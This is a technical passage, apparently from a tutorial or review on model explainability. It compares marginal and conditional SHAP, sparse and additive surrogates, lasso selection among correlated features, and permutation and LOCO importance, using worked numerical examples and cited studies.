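where X1 is standard normal and X2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability. X3 and X4 are correlated with each other but independent of the first two. The pure effect of X1 is zero and its full effect is 3·x1·x2. Under marginal SHAP, X1 and X2 each have a global score of 1.20, above the 1.00 of X3. A linear surrogate nonetheless keeps X3 and X4 and gives the other two coefficients of zero. Its fidelity is 0.59, so this can happen even when a surrogate captures more than half of the variance.

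The conflict disappears if we split the data by X2. Where X2 is 1, the model is 3·X1 plus the other terms, and both the pure and the full effect of X1 are 3·x1. Where X2 is −1, both are −3·x1. The linear surrogate for the whole population averages the slopes 3 and −3.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two methods fill in absent features in the same way, any difference between the pure, partial and full effects of a feature is a weighted sum of interactions involving that feature. The theorem doesn't cover linear surrogates. In the running example, the pure, partial and full effects of X1 are all 2(x1² − 1), yet the linear surrogate omits X1. So when the three effects agree, interactions can't be the reason a linear surrogate omits a feature, but a curved effect still can.

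GRANITE finds suitable regions by growing a tree. At each step, it tries splits on every feature and keeps the one that leaves the least disagreement between two explanations within the resulting parts. It later removes splits that reduce this disagreement too little.

Herbinger and colleagues applied it to a model of hourly bike rentals built with gradient boosting, the method XGBoost uses. Whether a day was a working day affected the predictions only through interactions. Predicted rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. One level of splits reduced the disagreement between pure and full effects to 30 percent of its original size, two levels to 12 percent, and three to 4 percent. Results for a neural network and a random forest were similar.

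The method works best when effects change abruptly. If the effect of one feature varies smoothly with another, it may require many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by modelling how the slope of f with respect to one feature changes with the others. For f = x1³ + x2 + 0.5·x1·x2, the slope in x1 is 3x1² + 0.5·x2. At a fixed x1, the slope varies only because of the interaction with x2, and plotting it shows the form of that interaction. SAILS is less reliable when features are strongly correlated or when three or more of them interact.

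### Surrogates that would keep the feature

Other kinds of surrogate can keep features that a linear one leaves out. The table shows how they handle X1 in the two basic examples, the curve 2(X1² − 1) and the balanced interaction X1·X2.

| Surrogate | X1 in the curve | X1 in the interaction | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | omits | omits | curves and interactions |
| Additive, with a curve for each feature | keeps | omits | interactions |
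| Greedy tree with a constant in each leaf | keeps | may omit | balanced interactions, fine detail of smooth effects |
| Greedy tree with a linear model in each leaf | keeps | keeps | balanced interactions of three or more features |
| Additive, with curves and pairs | keeps | keeps if it includes the pair | interactions of three or more features |

Tan, Hooker and colleagues compared several surrogates for a neural network that predicted bike rentals. The network's error on the actual rentals was 0.38. The error was 1.39 for a sparse linear surrogate, 0.98 for an additive surrogate with curves, and 0.60 for one with curves and pairwise interactions. A decision tree also reached 0.60. These errors measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the network, but they suggest that the network relied heavily on both curves and interactions. On a pneumonia dataset and a credit dataset, the linear surrogate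 predicted about as well as the network, so the more complex surrogates had little room to improve on it.

They also asked 50 people with some training in machine learning to answer questions about the bike model, each using one type of explanation. Everyone who saw the linear surrogate said demand increased with the hour of the day, and none noticed the rush-hour peaks. Of those who saw additive curves for five features, 75 percent described the morning and late-afternoon peaks. None of those who saw a tree with four levels described them, although such a tree can represent interactions. Additive curves seem a good first replacement for a linear surrogate when a person has to read the result.

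Curves also improve surrogates fitted around single predictions. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) replaced straight lines with splines, which are curves made by joining simple pieces, and changed how they sampled nearby inputs. Together, these changes reduced the error in imitating the black-box model by 32 percent on average.

A tree picks up the curve in the running example with its first split. The best first split separates inputs where X1 is above about 1.6 from the rest, and it alone explains 24 percent of the variance, more than the linear surrogate explains with all four features. But a tree with constant leaves has to approximate a slope in steps, so it needs many splits where a linear surrogate needs one coefficient.

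SLIM (surrogate locally-interpretable models) fits a simple additive model, such as a linear one, on each side of a possible split and judges the split by how well the two models fit. For X1·X2, a split on X1 leaves X2 on one side and −X2 on the other, and a line fits each perfectly. SLIM therefore immediately finds the interaction that CART may miss. It fails on X1·X2·X3 in the same way as CART, because a single split leaves a balanced interaction on each side.

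Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Random Forests* that a surrogate can closely match a forest's predictions while using different features. They compared 12 methods on 11 simulated settings and 67 real datasets. SLIM was the best overall at imitating regression forests, but no method was best for every purpose.

An additive model with pairwise terms has to include the right pairs. There are 66 possible pairs with 12 features and 4,186 with 92, so analysts usually consider only some of them. They commonly include an interaction only if at least one of its features has a main effect, which would exclude X1·X2 because neither X1 nor X2 has one.

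### What low fidelity implies about omitted features

The fidelity of a surrogate limits how important an omitted feature can be, provided that the features are independent. A surrogate that doesn't use feature i cannot reproduce any functional ANOVA term that involves it. The combined variance of those terms is therefore at most the variance that the surrogate leaves unexplained. The SHAP value of feature i is a sum of the same terms, each with a weight of 1 or less, and its mean absolute value cannot exceed its standard deviation. It follows that

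$$I_i \le \sqrt{1 - R^2}\;\cdot\;\mathrm{sd}(f)$$

where sd(f) is the standard deviation of the model's outputs.

With a fidelity of 0.20, an omitted feature could have a global SHAP score as high as 0.89 standard deviations of the output, so its omission is almost no evidence about whether the model relies on it. In the running example, X1 scores 0.61 standard deviations. A fidelity of 0.96 lowers the limit to 0.20, so an omitted feature can't be dominant but could still be useful. Because the limit is the square root of one minus the fidelity, a surrogate needs a fidelity of 0.99 to bring it down to 0.10.

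If features are correlated, a surrogate with a fidelity of 1 can still omit a feature that has a large marginal SHAP score, because another feature can take its place.

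## What happens when features are correlated?

Suppose a model takes a person's height in centimetres and in inches, converts the inches to centimetres, and outputs the average of the two. A surrogate that uses only the centimetre column reproduces every output on real data, so its fidelity is 1. Yet the model depends on both columns, and marginal SHAP gives each half the credit.

### Near-duplicates in the running example

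The same thing happens in a milder form to X3 and X4 in the running example, which have a correlation of 0.95. Together they contribute 0.6·X3 + 0.4·X4 to the output, and the variance of this sum is

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 + 2 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 0.95 = 0.976$$

For a given value of X3, the average value of X4 is 0.95 times as large, so the best prediction of the sum from X3 alone is 0.98·X3 (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98). This prediction has a variance of 0.960, which is 98.4 percent of the sum's variance. X4 can add only the remaining 1.6 percent, so a sparse surrogate gains almost nothing by including it. But raising X4 by one unit while holding the other features fixed raises f by 0.4, and it doesn't change the output of a surrogate that omits X4.

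Leaving out X4 also changes the coefficient of X3. The surrogate's output rises by 0.98 for each unit of X3, while f rises by only 0.6 if X3 changes alone. The 0.98 correctly describes the average difference in output between inputs one unit apart in X3, because their X4 values usually differ too.

Forward stepwise selection is especially prone to such omissions. *Least Angle Regression* calls it overly greedy because its second step may eliminate useful features that correlate with the first one selected.

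### What the lasso does with correlated features

In the running example, the lasso keeps both correlated features for most values of the penalty λ, although people often say that it picks one and drops the other. A well-known source for that claim, *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005), states more cautiously that the lasso tends to select only one feature, chosen arbitrarily, from a group with very high correlations.

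With the penalty written as before, we can follow the lasso by hand. The covariances of X3 and X4 with f are 0.98 and 0.97. As λ falls below 0.98, X3 enters with a coefficient of 0.98 − λ. The covariance of X4 with what is left over is then

$$0.97 - 0.95\,(0.98 - \lambda) = 0.039 + 0.95\lambda$$

X4 enters when this exceeds λ, which happens when λ is below 0.039/0.05 = 0.78. Below that value, both features stay in, with coefficients of about 0.6 − 0.51λ and 0.4 − 0.51λ. At λ = 0.1, these are 0.55 and 0.35.

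A penalty of 0.78 is severe. It shrinks the coefficient of X2 from 1 to 0.22 and lowers the surrogate's fidelity to 0.07, compared with 0.20 for least squares on the same two features. An analyst who chose λ for a close fit would use a much smaller value and keep X4, so the lasso drops X4 only if the analyst requires a very short list of features.

Correlation even delays the removal of X4 as λ increases. If X3 and X4 were uncorrelated, X4 would drop out at λ = 0.4. In general, for two features with coefficients a > b > 0 and a positive correlation ρ, the lasso keeps only the first when λ is between b(1 + ρ) and a + bρ. The width of this range is a − b, here 0.2, whatever the correlation.

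These results assume unlimited data. The lasso's choice becomes arbitrary when features are exact copies or too similar to distinguish with the available sample. For exact copies, Zou and Hastie prove that the lasso has no unique solution. It can divide the total coefficient between the copies in any proportion, including giving all of it to one, without changing the fit or the penalty.

Small samples have a similar effect on near-duplicates. The covariances of X3 and X4 with f differ by only 0.01, so chance can easily reverse their order. X4 correlates more strongly with f than X3 does in about 43 percent of random samples of 300 inputs, and a two-feature surrogate fitted to one of those samples would usually contain X4 instead of X3. With 10,000 inputs, X4 still has the stronger correlation in about 15 percent of samples.

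The outputs of f contain no noise, so most of this scatter comes from the curve in X1, which a linear surrogate cannot fit. If f consisted only of the X3 and X4 terms, 300 inputs would almost always put X3 ahead. According to the lecture notes *HDS6 penalized regression*, two features with correlation r require 1/(1 − r²) times as much data as uncorrelated features for equally precise coefficients, or about ten times as much when r = 0.95.

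Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, gave the first proof that the lasso can pick at random between two highly correlated features. In their setting, the outcome depends on a hidden quantity and on an observed feature with a slightly weaker effect. The analyst sees two slightly noisy copies of the hidden quantity. As the sample grows and the noise in the copies shrinks at a set rate, the lasso selects one of the copies first and the weaker feature second, and each copy's probability of being the one selected first approaches one half.

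This creates a problem for stability selection, a method that reruns the lasso on many random halves of the data and ranks features by how often it selects them. The lasso selects each copy about half the time and the weaker feature almost always, so the weaker feature ranks higher. In a simulation with ten copies, Faletto and Bien found that many weak features ranked above the copies. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) points out that this instability can occur even in datasets with few features, since the proof needs only three.

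Zou and Hastie's elastic net makes the choice less arbitrary by also penalizing the squared coefficients. That penalty is lowest when similar features split a coefficient equally, so they tend to enter or leave together. In the running example, adding 0.1 times the sum of squared coefficients to the objective narrows the range in which X3 appears without X4 from 0.78–0.98 to 0.93–0.98.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

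Conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the model doesn't use, as Janzing and colleagues showed with two identical features. This can also happen when the features are imperfectly correlated. Suppose the model is f = X1, where X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Marginal SHAP gives X1 a global score of 0.80 and X2 a score of 0.

Under conditional SHAP, learning X2 first moves the expected output from 0 to 0.9·x2, and learning it after X1 adds nothing, so the SHAP values are

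$$\phi_2 = 0.45\,x_2, \qquad \phi_1 = x_1 - 0.45\,x_2$$

The global scores are then about 0.50 for X1 and 0.36 for X2. A linear surrogate with X1 alone has a fidelity of 1, and the lasso does not select X2 at any penalty. Here the surrogate correctly shows that the model depends only on X1, and it would be wrong to read X2's conditional score as a sign of dependence.

More data does not correct this error. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) tested the model f = 2·X1 + X3 with an unused feature, X2, whose correlation with X1 was 0.8. Gnasso measured importance with a Shapley value based on squared error instead of the mean absolute SHAP value. The true importance of X2 was 1.28 in the conditional version and 0 in the marginal version. In 60 simulated samples of 500 inputs each, the conditional estimate for X2 was statistically significant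 every time, while the marginal estimate was significant in only 5 percent of samples.

The importance was significant because X2 carries information about the output. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) argue in *MinShap* that Shapley values are therefore poorly suited to selecting features. In their example, X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and only X3 influences the outcome directly. Each step adds independent noise of variance 1. The Shapley values, calculated as the variance each feature explains averaged over all orders of adding the features, are 2/6 for X1, 5/6 for X2 and 11/6 for X3, even though X1 and X2 add nothing once X3 is known.

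Zheng and Raskutti replace the average over orders with the minimum, which gives 0, 0 and 1. They prove that, under certain conditions, the minimum is zero exactly when a feature is redundant given the others. With enough data, this test would show that X4 in the running example is not redundant, because its contribution given X3 is small but not zero.

A surrogate can also select a feature that the model does not use. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) warns that the lasso may fail to distinguish an irrelevant feature from relevant ones that correlate highly with it. Suppose f = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are independent, and a third feature, X3, has a correlation of 0.7 with each but does not appear in f. All three have variance 1. The covariance of X3 with f is 1.4, while X1 and X2 each have a covariance of 1 with f. A one-feature surrogate therefore uses X3 and reaches a fidelity of 0.98. Marginal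 SHAP correctly gives X3 a score of zero in this case.

### Marginal or conditional SHAP?

Researchers still disagree about which value function to use. Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal SHAP on causal grounds. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The entered numbers influence only the output, even though the real features may influence one another in complicated ways. If we set some of the entered numbers by hand, the others keep their usual joint distribution, and the expected output is exactly the marginal value function. This argument requires no causal knowledge of the world outside the computer.

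Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models. In one experiment, they repeatedly drew four features from a dataset of smartphone movement recordings, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and computed SHAP values for it. The marginal values were closer to the correct attributions. But this result was almost guaranteed, because they had defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model.

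Chen and colleagues describe the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". To illustrate the first, they trained a logistic regression on loan records and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when features were ranked by marginal rather than conditional SHAP values. This result follows largely from the set-up, because each replacement changes the model's log odds of default by exactly the feature's marginal SHAP value.

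Chen and colleagues' evidence for conditional SHAP is less circular. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso model on the response and ranked the genes by global SHAP score. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. A lasso model may use only one gene from a correlated group, and conditional SHAP gives some credit to the others.

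An elastic net with marginal SHAP recovered the genes about as well, because the model itself spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. It took seconds to fit, while computing conditional SHAP took six hours. For discovering genes, changing the model may be a faster remedy than changing the version of SHAP.

Conditional SHAP can also help find hidden bias. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality risk without body mass index, but conditional SHAP still gave that feature credit because it correlates with features in the model, such as waist circumference. Similarly, a conditional score could reveal that a model's outputs vary with a sensitive characteristic that its developers deliberately excluded. Chen and colleagues add that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also detect this.

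Gnasso also thinks the choice depends on the purpose, and sees an advantage in conditional SHAP because it avoids evaluating the model on inputs that don't occur. Marginal SHAP is better suited to the narrower question of whether f depends on a feature, because an exact marginal score can be nonzero only if f uses that feature.

Neither version predicts what would happen if an applicant actually raised their income, because that could change other features too. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* that SHAP at least partly ignores the causal structure that generated the data.

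Readers often have to work out whether published SHAP scores are conditional or marginal. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while Gnasso reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for tree models, default to the marginal one. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper name the version it uses.

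Conditional SHAP is also harder to estimate, because the analyst must model how the absent features depend on the known ones. In Gnasso's simulations with two features at a correlation of 0.9, intervals meant to contain the true importance 95 percent of the time did so only 73 and 68 percent of the time, and larger samples did not fix this. Conditional SHAP is therefore least reliable when features are strongly correlated, which is also when it differs most from marginal SHAP.

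The regional method GRANITE can sometimes make the two versions agree. In its example, a feature X3 is either −1 or 1, and X4 equals X3 plus noise. Over the whole population, X4 gives information about X3, so the versions disagree. Herbinger and colleagues split the data by X3, which makes X3 constant within each part, and the versions then agree. If X3 were continuous, the data would have to be split into many narrow slices.

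### Shuffling a feature or leaving it out

Two other importance measures show the effect of redundancy more directly. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the inputs, which breaks its link to the other features, and measures how much the error grows. LOCO (leave one covariate out) removes the feature, refits a model without it, and measures how much accuracy drops. Both usually measure error against real outcomes, but to study a black-box model we can measure it against the outputs of f.

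Shuffling X4 in the running example replaces it with an independent value X4′. The mean squared change in the output is

$$0.4^2 \cdot \mathbb{E}\bigl[(X_4 - X_4')^2\bigr] = 0.16 \cdot 2 = 0.32$$

For LOCO, the refitted model can use X3 to predict X4. What it loses is only the part of X4 that X3 cannot predict:

$$0.4^2 \cdot (1 - 0.95^2) = 0.16 \cdot 0.0975 \approx 0.016$$

The results differ by a factor of about 20, and both are correct, because permutation importance measures how much the existing model relies on a feature, while LOCO measures how much information only that feature can supply. Suppose X3 and X4 are readings from two thermometers in a machine. If the second thermometer breaks and sends unrelated readings to the trained model, the model's outputs change by a mean square of 0.32. If the engineers instead remove that thermometer and train a new model to give the same outputs,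 the new model's outputs differ from the original's by a mean square of only 0.016.

Choosing between permutation importance and LOCO is like choosing between marginal SHAP and a sparse surrogate. Marginal SHAP, like permutation importance, evaluates the existing model on inputs that break a feature's correlation with the others. Stepwise selection of a surrogate's features is a form of LOCO in reverse, since it scores X4 by how much a refitted model improves when X4 is added. Adding X4 to a surrogate that already contains X2 and X3 raises fidelity by 0.0016, which is X4's LOCO value divided by the variance of f.

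Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare LOCO with Shapley values and recommend a version of LOCO. Their Shapley value averages LOCO values over all smaller sets of features, so it measures how well features predict the real outcome rather than how f uses them. They show that correlation distorts both measures. If the outcome depends only on the first of d identical features, that feature has a LOCO value of zero, and its Shapley value is 1/d of what it would be without the duplicates. If the outcome depends on all the features except the first, the first can still get a large Shapley value.

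"Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO" concludes that Shapley values are much more complicated than LOCO and require much more computation, with little added benefit. This criticism applies better to conditional SHAP than to marginal SHAP, which doesn't require refitting the model and gives no credit to duplicate features that the model doesn't use.

Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a version of LOCO that divides the result by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. For X4, this gives 0.0156/0.0975 = 0.16, the square of its coefficient in f. The correction is exact only for linear models, and it is undefined for perfect duplicates because the numerator and denominator are both zero.

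They also considered a decorrelated LOCO, the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the others. For X4 it is again 0.16, half the permutation importance. Estimating it from real outcomes requires predictions for combinations of features with little or no data. An analyst with a black-box model can query f at those combinations, but such inputs raise other problems.

Refitting can introduce errors too. In a simulated linear model with 21 features, Verdinelli and Wasserman found that standard random forests underestimated LOCO more as the correlation between features increased. Fitting a linear model first and then a forest to its residuals largely fixed the problem.

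### Treating correlated features as a group

Grouping correlated features avoids much of the trouble. SHAP then treats each group as a single player. For permutation importance, the analyst shuffles the group's values together, and for LOCO, the analyst refits the model without the whole group. The table shows the results for the running example, where the LOCO refit can use any form of model.

| Feature or group | Marginal SHAP score | Conditional SHAP score | Permutation importance | LOCO |
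|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 16 | 8 |
| X2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| X3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.035 |
| X4 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.016 |
| X3 and X4 as a group | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.95 | 0.98 |

X3 and X4 each have a LOCO score of almost zero, but as a group they score about as high as X2. The group's marginal and conditional scores are equal because the group is independent of the other features. Permutation importance is exactly twice LOCO in every row except those for X3 and X4 alone. This is because shuffling replaces a feature with another random value, while a refitted model can use the average, so the factor of two is unrelated to correlation.

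Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for features with correlations of about 0.9 or more. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting the group with one feature, then repeatedly adding the feature that correlates most with the group and recomputing LOCO. When the group starts with X4, adding X3 raises LOCO from 0.016 to 0.98, which shows that X4 looked unimportant because X3 could replace it.

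Groups also make sparse selection more stable. Faletto and Bien's method counts how often the lasso selects at least one member of a group, so that near-duplicates no longer split the vote. It then replaces the group with an average of its members. In the running example, this gives the surrogate

g = X2 + 1.00·(X3 + X4)/2

The average explains 99.9 percent of the variance that X3 and X4 contribute together, compared with 98.4 percent for X3 alone. The coefficient is also correct when both features change together, because raising each by one unit raises f by 1.

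Grouping features by pairwise correlation can miss redundancy. In the example f = X1 + X2, the unused feature X3 has a correlation of only 0.7 with each of X1 and X2, so a threshold of 0.9 would leave it ungrouped. Yet X1 and X2 together explain 98 percent of its variance. Regressing each feature on all the others would reveal this redundancy.

A group score also cannot show which members the model uses. If X2 is a near-duplicate of X1 and f = X1, the group of both has a high score even though f ignores X2. To find out which one f uses, an analyst has to change one feature while holding the other fixed. If the two are strongly correlated, this means querying f on inputs that rarely or never occur.

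## What does a large or small SHAP score prove?

Marginal SHAP already queries f on inputs that break up correlated features, and this gives it one firm guarantee. If a feature's marginal SHAP value is non-zero for any input, f depends on that feature. To see why, take one marginal contribution of feature i, and write R for the features that are neither i nor in the coalition S:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) - f(x_S, X_i, X_R)\bigr]$$

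The two inputs on the right differ only in feature i. If f does not depend on feature i, the difference is zero for every coalition, so the SHAP value is also zero.

The formula also sets a minimum size for the effect. A SHAP value is a weighted average of such differences, so at least one of them must be at least as large as the SHAP value. If floor area has a global SHAP score of $8,000 in a house-price model, there must be two possible inputs that differ only in floor area and have predicted prices at least $8,000 apart.

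A nonzero marginal SHAP score proves that the model depends on the feature, and a sparse surrogate that omits the feature can't refute this. In the running example, the marginal score of 1.94 for X1 proves that f depends on X1, even if X1 does little to improve a linear fit.

The guarantee holds only for exact values, because estimation error can give a small score to a feature that f ignores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that it also fails for conditional SHAP. In the earlier example, where f = X1, the unused feature X2 had a conditional score of 0.36.

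Even an exact marginal score may reflect only inputs that never occur. Each input in the formula can combine values from two different rows of the data, and the combination may be impossible. Suppose a model takes a person's height in centimetres and in inches and outputs

f = cm + 10·(cm − 2.54·inches)

For every real person the bracket is zero, so the model outputs the height in centimetres. If heights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the outputs differ from their mean by about 8 on average. The marginal SHAP scores are much larger, at about 88 for the centimetre column and 80 for the inches column. A surrogate that uses only the centimetre column has a fidelity of 1. The large score for inches correctly shows that f depends on that column, but this dependence never affects a real prediction. Linear regressions on near-duplicate columns can produce large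 coefficients of opposite sign, like those in f.

### Zero scores for features that matter

A SHAP value of zero for one prediction proves very little, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three features, x1, x2 and x3, that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs x1 if x3 is 0, and x2 if x3 is 1. Suppose all three features are 1. If we know only x1, learning x3 lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5. If we know only x2, learning x3 raises it from 0.75 to 1. If we know neither or both, learning x3 doesn't change the expected output. The SHAP value of x3 is therefore 0, although x3 determines which of the other features the model uses.

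Averaging over many inputs removes this problem. When x1 and x2 differ, the SHAP value of feature 3 has a magnitude of 0.25, so its global score is 0.125.

But a global score can also be zero for a feature that matters, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues show. In their example, the data lie on a ring in the plane of two features. The output of f varies with feature 1 even among points on the ring with the same value of feature 2, yet the marginal SHAP value of feature 1 is zero everywhere on the ring. They found f by linear programming, which works because SHAP values are linear in the outputs of f. Marginal SHAP also evaluates f off the ring, so they could choose outputs there that cancel the effect on the ring.

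A smaller example shows the cancellation in full. Let

f = x1·(1 − 6·x2)

and suppose the data contain only the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), in equal numbers. The table gives the marginal SHAP values for all six combinations in the extended support.

| x1 | x2 | In the data | f | SHAP value of feature 1 | SHAP value of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | yes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
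| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | no | 5 | 3 | 2 |

For the input (1, 0), learning the value of feature 1 first moves the expected output from 0 to −1, because x2 is 1 in a third of the data and 1 − 6·⅓ = −1. Learning it after feature 2 moves the expected output from 0 to 1. Feature 1's SHAP score is the average of these two changes, which is 0.

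On the data, f always equals x1, because x1 is 0 whenever x2 is 1. A linear surrogate that uses only feature 1 therefore has a fidelity of 1. The global SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1 and 0.67 for feature 2, even though feature 1 alone is enough to predict f on the data. In this case, the surrogate is more useful than the SHAP scores to a user who wants to understand real predictions.

An exact zero requires a coefficient of exactly 6, which ordinary training would hardly ever produce. A misleadingly low score is easier to get. With a coefficient of 5, feature 1 scores 0.11 and feature 2 scores 0.56, even though f still equals x1 on all the data. Training does little to constrain a model's outputs for inputs that never occur, so we can't assume those outputs are harmless.

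### Permuting the columns

Feature 1 has large SHAP values in the last two rows of the table, which suggests checking SHAP values over the whole extended support as a remedy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that f ignores a feature over the whole extended support if and only if the feature's marginal SHAP value is zero at every point of it. Zeros on the data alone are enough only if the data already cover the extended support.

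Their general proof uses Lie algebra, but functional ANOVA gives a short argument when the features are independent. SHAP then splits each term equally among its features, and the terms are uncorrelated, so they can't cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_i^2\bigr] = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_T)}{|T|^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{d^2} \sum_{T \ni i} \mathrm{Var}(f_T)$$

Here T runs over the sets of features that contain i, and d is the number of features. The last sum is the mean squared error of the best approximation to f that doesn't use feature i. If this error is above zero, the SHAP values can't all be zero.

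The same inequality covers small, nonzero scores. If the outputs of f lie between 0 and 1, no SHAP value exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the mean of φ² is at most the global score. The error from discarding feature i is then at most d² times its global score, which is essentially the bound that Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove.

They make the features independent by shuffling each column of the data separately, then compute SHAP values on the shuffled data. In the small example, this raises the score of feature 1 from 0 to 0.67. They prove a similar bound for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for sampling error. This bound holds even when Kernel SHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly.

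The bound is weak for realistic numbers of features. A constant prediction of 0.5 never has a mean squared error above 0.25 on outputs between 0 and 1, so a bound above 0.25 is useless. With 12 features, the bound is useful only if the global score is below 0.0017. If f has no interactions among more than two features, we can replace d² with 4, which raises the threshold to about 0.06.

The bound also applies to the average error over the shuffled data. If real inputs make up only a small part of the shuffled combinations, a feature with a tiny score could still matter for many real predictions. A feature with a large score on shuffled data may be redundant on real data, like the inches column. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their procedure to people who already use SHAP scores to remove features, but don't recommend it as the first choice for that task. They list ten published studies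 that interpret features by global SHAP score, including one on wastewater treatment that picked out 4 of 32 features.

Whether a feature can be discarded also depends on what we want to keep. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate several meanings of irrelevance. A feature may be irrelevant because the model does not use it, because it adds no information to the other features, because removing it leaves predictions equally accurate, or because changing it has no causal effect on the outcome. They prove that the first two meanings coincide on the data support if the outcome is an exact and sufficiently smooth function of the features and the feature still varies continuously when the others are fixed.

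A black-box model's outputs are always an exact function of its inputs, so only the other conditions need checking. X4 in the running example meets them, but the inches column does not, because the centimetre column determines its value.

### Can SHAP show what happens near one input?

People often use SHAP values to judge how a prediction would change if a feature changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP values alone may answer this no better than random guessing. The paper cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival.

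Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, also called local accuracy, is the adding-up property of SHAP values. Linearity, as they define it, means that if f is a sum of single-feature terms, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. Marginal SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of f along a straight path from a reference input to the input of interest.

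Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The user sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses, such as "f is flat in this feature near x" and "f rises with this feature near x". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all models that fit the hypothesis. Their theorem states that

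$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip, with ½ for each, already reaches this limit.

The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Suppose the feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we want to explain a model f's prediction at 0.1. The SHAP value is then f(0.1) minus the average of f. Take one model that is flat between −0.1 and 0.3, and another that rises there. By raising or lowering their outputs outside that interval, we can change their averages to give both models any SHAP value we like at 0.1, including zero. If we give them the same value, no test based on it can tell the models apart.

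The theorem assumes that the data contain values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models can combine any of the behaviours being compared near x with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

This result is consistent with the guarantee for non-zero scores. A model that is flat near x but has a non-zero SHAP value at x must depend on the feature somewhere else, though the SHAP value does not show where.

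Even for simple models, the sign of a SHAP score can mislead a user about whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2 and a feature with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. At x = 1, the slope of f is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The SHAP score is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 4. The signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 4, which is the case for about 31 percent of these models.

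A worst-case theorem might not describe models trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. They then tested how well attributions predicted whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning more variable than in 80 percent of comparable cases.

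SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some tabular tasks, methods that use only the model's behavior near an input did much better. These included the plain gradient and LIME, which fits a linear surrogate around a single prediction. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

The tabular results are good evidence against reading a SHAP value as a local slope. The image results are weaker evidence, because the SHAP software hid groups of pixels while the test changed one pixel at a time. Neither set of experiments tested whether a global SHAP score identifies the features a model uses somewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly to answer local questions.

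### High scores for "irrelevant" features

Huang and Marques-Silva raise the different objection that an irrelevant feature can have a larger SHAP value than every relevant one. Their main example has four features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0. The SHAP values are −0.12 for each of the first three features and 0.17 for feature 4. But if the first three features are all 1, the output is 0 whatever the value of feature 4. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. Here the only such set consists of features 1, 2 and 3, so feature 4 is irrelevant. Changing feature 4 is also never necessary to change the prediction, because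 any set of changes that turns the output to 1 still works if feature 4 stays the same.

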